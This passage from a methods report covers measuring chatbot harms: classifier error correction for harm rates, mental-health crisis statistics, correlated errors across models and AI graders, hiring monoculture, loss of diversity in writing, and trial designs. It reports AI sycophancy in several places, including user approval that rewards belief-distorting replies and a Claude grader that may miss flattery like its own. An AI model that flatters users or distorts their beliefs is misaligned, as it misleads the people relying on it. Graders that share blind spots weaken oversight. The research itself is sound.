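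The grader misclassified some conversations as authority projection. Among 539 conversations that it marked as moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was users requiring Claude to call *them* "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

A developer can correct a rate if it knows two things about its classifier. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate is the true cases that it catches plus the harmless conversations that it flags by mistake:

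$$\text{observed rate}=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $p$ gives:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Take the observed rate of 1 in 1,300 for severe reality distortion, and suppose that the whole process has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. These two values are invented, since the study does not report them for severe cases. Then:

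$$\text{true rate}=\frac{0.000769+0.9995-1}{0.80+0.9995-1}\approx 0.000337$$

The corrected rate of harm is about 1 in 3,000 conversations, less than half the observed rate. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 1,150 of 1.5 million conversations. Roughly 750 of those would be harmless and 400 harmful, and it would miss another 100 harmful conversations.

The invented values are plausible. In a separate check, the screener discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full grader rated moderate or severe on any measure. If the grader then caught 90% of the remaining true cases, overall sensitivity would be 79%. For specificity, 750 false alarms would mean that the grader wrongly flagged about one in 147 of the 110,233 conversations that reached it.

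Small changes in specificity have a large effect:

| Specificity (with 80% sensitivity) | True rate behind an observed 1 in 1,300 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 99.95% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 99.93% | 1 in 11,500 |
| 99.90% | Impossible: false alarms alone would exceed the observed rate |

Sensitivity matters less. Halving it to 40% in the worked example would roughly double the true rate, to 1 in 1,500.

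Fifty conversations are too few to show which row of this table applies. By the rule of three, showing that specificity is at least 99.95% would take about 6,000 harmless conversations without one false alarm. It would take less work to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations and record what share are actually harmful. In the example, this share would be about 35%, and multiplying the observed rate by it and dividing by the sensitivity gives the same 1 in 3,000. The reviewers would need conversations that users had agreed to share, and those may differ from the rest.

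The severe rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Any error in the rate carries over to their calculation that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. With the invented values, the total would still be about 34,000 conversations a day.

### Why the flagged share rose, and why users liked those conversations

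Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which Anthropic keeps for longer. In more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, which a release alone would not explain. Users were also discussing riskier subjects more often, but that can't be the whole explanation because the share rose within those subjects too.

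The trend could also reflect a change in who rates conversations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations show the problem, and that most of the others are complaints about bad code. If Claude gets better at code and half of the other 950 ratings disappear, the share rises from 5% to about 9.5%, even though the number of problem conversations stays the same. The trend is a good reason to check ordinary traffic every month, but it is weak evidence that Claude was becoming more harmful.

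The ratings are more troubling, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, presumably because many of them regretted it. But it stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because people don't usually know when a belief they hold is false.

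A company that trained on these ratings could therefore reward the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented prompts, using a preference model, which scores answers during training. They sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Anthropic's training signal was thus better than raw approval on this test, but it did nothing to remove the problem.

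### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Along with its estimates of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, OpenAI published rates in October 2025 for signs of two kinds of mental-health emergency:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
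| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user and message columns for suicide measure different things. Readers also cannot add up the rows, because one person may appear in several, so the share of users with at least one sign could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported these rates alongside a user base of more than 800 million a week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted them to 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share of users in each group had not changed in a year, the counts would now be at least 700,000 and 1.5 million.

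OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, is newer but measures use rather than distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. A small group could still be using it all evening, so the low average offers little reassurance about them.

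The crisis figures have the same weakness as Anthropic's rates. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more true cases, and compares this to testing for a disease so rare that even a very accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones. But its announcement doesn't give its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot correct the figures.

These rates also measure distress, not harm by ChatGPT. They would count someone who mentions suicide even if ChatGPT's reply persuades them to call a friend. Estimating the number of harmful replies requires knowing how often ChatGPT answers such people badly. OpenAI reports that an update cut unsatisfactory replies in real use by an estimated 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but does not give the rate before or after. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that such tests are deliberately hard, so GPT-5's 9% failure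 rate on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm can't be used as the rate in real use.

### Conversations, messages and users

Anthropic found severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, or 0.3%. OpenAI found signs of suicidal planning in 0.15% of weekly users. These rates don't show whether Claude's users are more troubled than ChatGPT's, because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of users. Anthropic's category is also much wider, since it includes people overwhelmed by bereavement or debt.

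Suppose that every user has ten conversations a week and that 1 in 1,300 conversations contains some harm. If each affected user has only one harmful conversation, 0.77% of users experience harm that week. If all ten of an affected user's conversations are harmful, 0.077% do. The rate per conversation is the same in both cases, so converting it into a rate per user requires knowing how the harmful conversations are distributed among users.

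The length of the period matters in the same way. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week and they are the same people every time, the share over a year is also 0.15%. If they are different people every week, it is 7.8%. A developer could follow up with a small group of people in lasting trouble, but a large, changing group would depend on the chatbot replying well the first time.

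Companies could avoid this confusion by publishing the rates per message, per conversation and per user, all for the same definition and week. They could also report how many affected users had one bad conversation, how many had two to five, and how many had more. The makers of the companion chatbot should do the same, because their limit of 100 bad conversations a week could be reached by 100 people who each had one or by 15 people who had one almost every night.

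### What outsiders can measure

Researchers outside the companies can ask people to donate their chat histories. Unlike a company's sample of single transcripts, these let researchers follow the same person for months and then interview them. But people choose whether to donate, and the worst-affected users may be too ill to take part. If users with an embarrassing or frightening history are half as likely as others to donate, the rate of harm among donors will be about half the true rate, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

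Public chat datasets can differ widely in how people use the chatbots. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain conversations from people who used free chatbots under terms that let researchers release the chats. Tamkin and colleagues compared both with Claude's own traffic. Coding was common in all three, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS had more users testing what a model could or would do. The rate of harmful requests in LMSYS would therefore partly reflect how many of its users were testing the model's limits.

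Public posts are another source. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and had a model pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. A model then sorted these into 12 categories and 47 narrower groups. They included harms that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. A company would struggle to find this grief in its chat records, because the conversations have stopped. Posts can also come from people who never used the product, such as a friend neglected by someone who uses a companion chatbot.

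The researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms and counted fear and dread as well as events, so 575,000 out of 5.7 million does not mean a 10% rate of harm. They acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and that AI may have written some of the posts.

Their filter also made more mistakes than its reported scores suggest. They checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 35 were about AI harms, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 may not belong, though later steps should remove some. One of the 50 rejected posts was also about AI harms, which gives the reported sensitivity of 97%. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. If one in 50 of all rejected posts was about AI harms, the filter missed about 100,000, and its sensitivity was closer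 to 80%. One miss in a sample of 50 is too little evidence to be sure of either number.

For these reasons, posts are much better for discovering a harm than for counting it. A sudden rise in complaints can also give a company reason to examine its own records, provided somebody checks whether news coverage caused the rise.

### When companies measure themselves

All the rates from private conversations in this section come from companies measuring their own products. Anthropic chose the definition, the week and the cut-off for "severe", and it had Claude Opus 4.5 grade conversations with other Claude models. If Opus 4.5 tends to flatter users in the same way as the models it grades, it may classify some flattering replies as harmless. A company can also withhold a result it dislikes without outsiders knowing.

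In Anthropic's favor, *Who's in Charge?* lists affiliations outside the company for two of its four authors, reports unflattering results, and includes its grading instructions. With those instructions, other companies could apply the same definitions to their own traffic. Outsiders could apply them to donated chats, using another developer's model as the grader, to see whether the ratings depend on Claude. But outsiders still could not check the 1.5 million conversations behind the rates.

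Outside tests are better at finding failures than at measuring how often they occur. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts and judged the product an unacceptable risk. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked and that most of the tests may have ended too soon. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI's records could show how often real parents get an alert in time, but the testers cannot see them.

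The same report includes a company figure that means little without a comparison. OpenAI said that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, but many chats would have ended by then anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group for a short time.

An independent body could measure the accuracy of a company's classifier without access to the company's whole archive. It could have clinicians label several thousand conversations from consenting users, including many that the classifier had not flagged, and publish the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Readers could use these figures to correct the company's published rate, though imperfectly, because consenting users may not be typical. They could see whether a published rate of 1 in 1,300 is likely to mean a true rate of 1 in 1,200 or 1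 in 11,500, which they cannot do now.

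## Measuring whether outputs and decisions become more alike

Counting harmful conversations will miss harms that arise only across many conversations. Suppose a town is flooding and 20,000 drivers ask a chatbot for the best way out. If it recommends the same bridge to all of them, each driver gets a sensible answer, but the bridge jams. Ideas can also narrow. A charity that asks 500 supporters for slogans may receive 500 good ones built on three ideas, because most of the supporters asked a chatbot. Similar decisions can cause harm too, since the same applicants may be shut out of every job when employers decide alike, and a danger that gets past one safety system may get past them all when those systems make the same decisions.

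### Four measures

To compare texts, software turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$ is $x\cdot y/(\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert)$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and usually near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Testers average this similarity over every pair of texts.

This average does not show how many ideas the texts contain. For that, a person or a model sorts the answers by their main idea. If idea $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of the answers, the effective number of ideas is:

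$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\Big)$$

If ten ideas are equally common, their effective number is ten, and the number falls as a few ideas come to dominate. Two other measures apply to decisions that can be right or wrong, or that accept or reject people.

| Measure | Small example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | Three stories have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so the average is 0.7 | Stories of the same length, on the same subject, by people without AI |
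| Effective number of ideas | Of 100 slogans, 80 use one idea and two other ideas have 10 each, so the effective number is 1.9 | People's own answers to the same request |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Two models both fail 20 questions and give the same wrong answer to 12 of them, or 60% | 33%, if each picks at random from three wrong options |
| Share whom everyone rejects | Three employers each reject 40% of applicants, and 15% of applicants are rejected by all three | 6.4%, if the employers decide independently |

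### How correlation changes the number of failures

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies use AI programs to check prescriptions, and each program misses 1% of dangerous drug combinations. On average, ten programs will miss any given combination. The number will nearly always be close to ten if the programs' mistakes are independent, but it will vary more the more strongly their mistakes are correlated.

Let $n$ be the number of programs, $p$ the chance that each one fails, and $\rho$ the correlation between the failures of any two. Each program contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number failing, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $\rho p(1-p)$. The variance is therefore:

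$$np(1-p)+n(n-1)\rho p(1-p)=np(1-p)\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

With $n=1{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, the mean number of failed programs is 10 whatever the correlation $\rho$. The standard deviation is about 3 when $\rho=0$ and about 32 when $\rho=0.1$. At $\rho=0.1$, the share of programs that fail varies as much as it would among ten independent programs.

The correlation does not show how bad the worst case is. Two very different patterns both give a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 32. In one, one combination in 11 is missed by about 109 pharmacies, and the rest are missed by none. A patient who asked at a second pharmacy would probably be safe. In the other, one combination in 1,000 is missed by every pharmacy, about one in ten is missed by none, and each of the rest is missed by about ten. A patient taking the combination that every pharmacy misses could visit all the pharmacies in the country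 without getting a warning. Testers should therefore report the worst inputs they found as well as the correlation.

They also need to test many programs on the same inputs, because a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 10 but is very hard to detect with two programs. Both would miss about two combinations in 10,000, instead of the one expected without the correlation.

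### Different models, same mistakes

Buying models from different companies may not make their mistakes independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice.

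Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that two models are alike, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to attract unrelated people too. Two models may also give the same "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken and both are right. But neither explanation easily accounts for one pair of models, one sold by Google and the other by a company called Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but a buyer who chose both for variety would have gained almost none.

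Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. The models in this study are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a September 2026 study of automated graders, also found correlated errors, in this case between language models and another kind of AI judge. The correlation persisted with each vendor's higher-tier models. These correlated errors are another reason for red teams to check AI graders against human labels.

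Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rank résumés for simulated employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers with the same job description all used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. With different models, about 20% would get none. This is far more than the $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, expected if the employers chose independently at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, and a good employer would have rejected them too.

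### Applicants whom every employer rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and scores the results with a model it builds for each client. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications.

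To calculate what independence would predict, the researchers multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied for, then averaged over people. If $r_j$ is the rejection rate of position $j$ and $A_i$ is the set of positions that person $i$ applied for, the predicted share of $N$ people with no success is:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j\in A_i} r_j$$

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them. If rejections were independent and every position had the average rejection rate, about 3% would have been. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected every time, while the same rough calculation predicts 0.02%. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 21 people. But the share of people rejected for every position exceeded the researchers' more careful prediction at every number of applications.

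The software is one possible cause. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at several employers. Another possible cause is that some applicants were weaker than others, and the researchers had no independent measure of quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is limited because the fictitious applications were meant to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so some would be rejected everywhere even if no two employers shared any software. A better test would put the same real applicants through several vendors' assessments.

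The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

Economists and philosophers disagree about how harmful this is. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several employers switch to one shared algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. However, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out completely. One reason for doubt is that employers still have vacancies to fill. In a simulated job market with a fixed number of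 jobs, Kim and colleagues found that hired applicants got employers they liked better when all employers used the same model, because favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Someone whom the shared model always ranks last would not get this benefit. A red team should therefore follow the same people over many applications and measure how long they go without a job, since counting missed interviews may overstate the harm.

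### Do models also share ideas?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

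Those scores are high partly because answers to the same question are bound to resemble one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. The answers therefore do converge, but much less than a comparison with unrelated texts would suggest.

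Sorting the answers by idea gives a clearer result. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people do so now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that did include people. Individually, the models were at least as creative as people, but their answers were much more alike than people's. This comparison with people is better evidence of narrowing than a high similarity score alone.

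### What happens to people's writing

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) is the best-known experiment on writers. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some had no AI, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure of how publishable they seemed. The least creative writers gained the most.

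The stories by writers with access to AI were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity to the rest of the group rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one AI idea and 0.72 points for those offered five. Doshi and Hauser express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range among unaided writers, which makes them sound larger. Their experiment still shows how harm can arise without anyone making a bad choice, since each writer does better by using the AI while readers get a narrower selection. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) later combined 61 results from 19 studies and also found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity.

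Outside experiments, a change in style is easy to mistake for a change in ideas. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives on a Reddit forum had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. The measure, cosine similarity between text embeddings, gave longer texts higher scores. The same comments averaged 0.904 when cut to 10 words and 0.968 when cut to 150. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, so the forum appeared to grow more diverse and then suddenly stop.

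To check, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. These random series reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals, and the difference disappeared once they corrected for length. Any study of similarity over time should include this placebo test, which takes little extra computation because it reuses existing embeddings. Doshi and Hauser's result held with three other embedding models, but one common statistical correction reversed it. Liu and Shu attribute the reversal to the correction, which exaggerates small differences between typical stories.

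AI makes style more uniform when it rewrites people's work. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Dehghani, 2025) covers seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. AI rewriting kept the core content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. This can matter even if no ideas are lost. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), the researchers were worse at inferring writers' personal traits from the edited texts, and such clues can help identify mental illness. But few people have AI rewrite everything, so *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which looked for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts, treats its own rewriting experiment as an upper limit.

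Programmers show the same split between style and substance. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code that people submitted to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, from 2019 to mid-2026. The code's wording became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems did.

### When agreement is a good sign

People who get better information often agree more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some of them talked to a chatbot, which tended to take their side, before deciding. Among those who used the chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot, although most of the 249 experts surveyed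 had expected it to push people further apart. Chatbot users also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A red team that treated all convergence as harm would have counted this improvement as harm too.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that, among 52,000 chess players, feedback from AI improved individual play but led players towards similar openings. These results are harder to judge because the loss of variety may be acceptable if those openings are simply better, but players who stop exploring may miss something better still.

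People also converge without AI. Liu and Shu chose 30 major political events in advance and found that Reddit comments became more alike in the week of an event and the week after. The effect was gone by the sixth week. It came from people discussing the same subject, with no sign that they discussed it in the same way. Reddit's left-wing and right-wing users had also grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), group discussion narrowed the range of opinions whether or not people had prepared with AI, but most of all among those who had. Without a group that doesn't use AI, a before-and-after comparison would count all of this convergence as an effect of AI.

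### Searching for harmful convergence

A red team should start by identifying the harm, because most convergence is harmless. In the pharmacy example, the harm is that nearly all the programs miss the same dangerous drug combination. In the flooded town, it is that too many drivers are sent down the same road, even though that road is a correct answer for each of them.

The team then collects answers from many independent users or systems. For the chatbot, it uses fresh accounts and questions in different people's words, since sending one prompt 1,000 times would exaggerate the sameness. For the pharmacies, it runs every program on the same combinations. The team ranks the inputs by how much harm the same answer would cause if everyone got it and by how far agreement exceeds the comparison level. It then tries inputs similar to the highest-ranked ones, such as related drugs or other towns.

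Some inputs will cause many programs to fail purely by chance. If 20 independent programs each fail 10% of the time, six or more will fail on about 11 of every 1,000 inputs. The team should therefore retest its worst inputs with new users or with programs it did not use in the search, since any deterministic programs from the search would only repeat their first answers.

Next, the team tests remedies one at a time:

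- **Varied models.** The résumé test suggests that these can help a lot, but the team has to measure how far their mistakes overlap, because different brand names prove little.
- **Varied prompts.** When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the obvious answer, the commonest idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and more answers became impossible to classify. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes giving people AI partners with different personalities.
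- **Varied sampling.** This means adding randomness to how a model picks its words. Jiang and colleagues tried a method meant to increase variety, and 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. For the flooded town, a better approach is to choose at random among the safe roads in proportion to how many cars each can carry. The same idea might have helped the 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents that picked one branch name.

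Each remedy should also be checked for quality, because answers can become more varied by getting worse. Suppose that using different programs cuts the correlation between the pharmacies' failures from 0.1 to 0.02 but raises each program's failure rate from 1% to 1.5%. The average number of pharmacies that miss a dangerous combination rises from 10 to 15, while the standard deviation falls from 32 to about 18. If every missed warning does the same harm, patients are worse off. The change is worthwhile only if many pharmacies missing the same combination does much more harm than the same number of misses spread over different combinations, for instance because patients then have nowhere to get a correct second opinion. Sharing one program also has the advantage that, once the red team finds a combination every pharmacy misses, a single update can fix them all.

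## Finding out whether AI use causes changes in people and society

Lonely people may be more likely than others to use a companion chatbot heavily, and this alone can produce a large gap in loneliness between its heavy and light users. Suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 people are lonely, and 30% of them become heavy users, compared with 10% of those who aren't lonely. Then 43% of the heavy users are lonely but 16% of everyone else, even if the chatbot doesn't affect anyone's loneliness.

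Comparing a country before and after chatbots arrived avoids this problem but creates another, because prices, laws and other technologies changed over the same years. To show that AI caused a change, testers need an estimate of what would have happened without it. Five designs, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest, can provide this estimate.

| Design | What the chatbot's makers would do | What could make the answer wrong |
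|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Assign volunteers at random to the new version, the old version or no chatbot | Many participants drop out, or they use the chatbot less than real users do |
| Staggered release | Launch in some regions months before others, ideally in random order | Something else happens in only some of the regions |
| Natural experiment | Compare users' contact with friends before, during and after an outage | Users switch to another chatbot |
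| Panel survey | Question the same people every few months | Some other event changes both a person's use and their loneliness |
| Comparison with past trends | Extend the trend from before the launch and measure the gap | The trend would have changed anyway |

The ranking is only approximate. A ban that affects everyone overnight can be more convincing than a trial that half the participants abandon.

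### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked), which made nine conditions. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or excessive use.

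The first version of the paper reported that people assigned to either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the assigned mode affected how long people spent. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Comparing text and voice users who both spent six minutes a day therefore compares people unusually keen on text with typical voice users, which undoes some of the randomisation. An updated version of the paper found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any measured outcome, according to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026).

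How large an effect could the trial have missed? Let $d$ be the standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group (or arm) of a trial needs about this many people:

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Each mode had about 327 people, which is enough to detect a standardised effect of about 0.22. On the loneliness scale, which ran from 1 to 4 and had a standard deviation of 0.77, that is about 0.17 points. Adjusting for people's starting scores, as Fang and colleagues did, makes a trial more sensitive. If starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.85, the trial could have detected an effect of about 0.12. Detecting an effect of 0.1 without this adjustment takes about 1,600 people per arm.

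The null result is therefore fairly good evidence that choosing voice over text makes no large difference to people who talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT itself has an effect, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers first measured dependence and compulsive use after a week of chatting, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

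People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This finding is the closest to the worry about companion chatbots, but the researchers did not assign the extra use, so the finding has the same weakness as any comparison of heavy and light users. OpenAI's accompanying report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds three months of usage data on about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. These people used ChatGPT much more than most of the trial's participants, but they also chose how much to use it.

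A later trial could vary chat time indirectly by sending a randomly chosen half of the participants a daily reminder to chat. If the reminder raised average use by three minutes and loneliness by 0.03 points, each extra minute would account for about 0.01 points. This calculation assumes that the reminder affects loneliness only through chatting, so its wording would have to be bland.

### Trials of flattery and companionship

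Stronger evidence comes from trials that change how the chatbot responds to users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of a sample that matched the US census. After three weeks with a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

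This supports the early steps of the mechanism suspected in the companion chatbot, but it does not show that anybody lost a friend. People can be less satisfied with a conversation without coming close to ending a friendship, and they may recover once the novelty wears off. Still, a company that suspects this mechanism can now justify investigating it without relying on correlations.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a larger trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers found a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes it behave more as if it wanted a relationship. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to give each participant a warmer or cooler version of the same model. In a second trial,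 1,506 other people had only one such conversation during the month. Comparing the two trials separates the effect of the model's manner from the effect of talking to it every weekday, which a test of single conversations cannot do.

Neither of these comparisons requires a group without AI, but testing whether people should use a companion chatbot at all does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group and checked daily that participants had done their assigned task.

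Even large trials are poor at detecting harm to a small minority. If a companion chatbot lowered well-being by one standard deviation, but only for the 0.15% of users who are heavily attached to it, the average effect across all users would be 0.0015 standard deviations. By the formula above, a trial would need about 7 million people per arm to detect that effect. A trial that recruited only heavily attached users could be far smaller, but the researchers would have to be ready to stop it if participants got worse.

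### Staggered releases, bans and suspensions

Companies rarely release a product everywhere at once, and researchers can use the delay as an experiment. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before it reached Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the place without the tool from the change in the places with it. For instance, if signatures per petition fell by 5% in Britain and 4% in Australia over the same weeks, the method would attribute only one percentage point of Britain's fall to the tool. The study found that the tool changed how petitions were written but not how they fared. Researchers who had measured only the writing could easily have overstated the importance of that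 change.

Change.org did not choose the countries at random, and an Australian election during those eleven weeks could have distorted the comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a synthetic control (a weighted mix of places chosen to match the treated ones before the release) instead of Australia alone, and got consistent results. A company that planned ahead could randomize the order of release at little expense.

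Governments sometimes create an experiment by accident. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, software developers there immediately became 8.7% less productive, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). Some of them probably avoided the ban by using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If 30% of the developers did so and lost no productivity, the others would have lost about 12.4%, since the 8.7% is an average over both groups.

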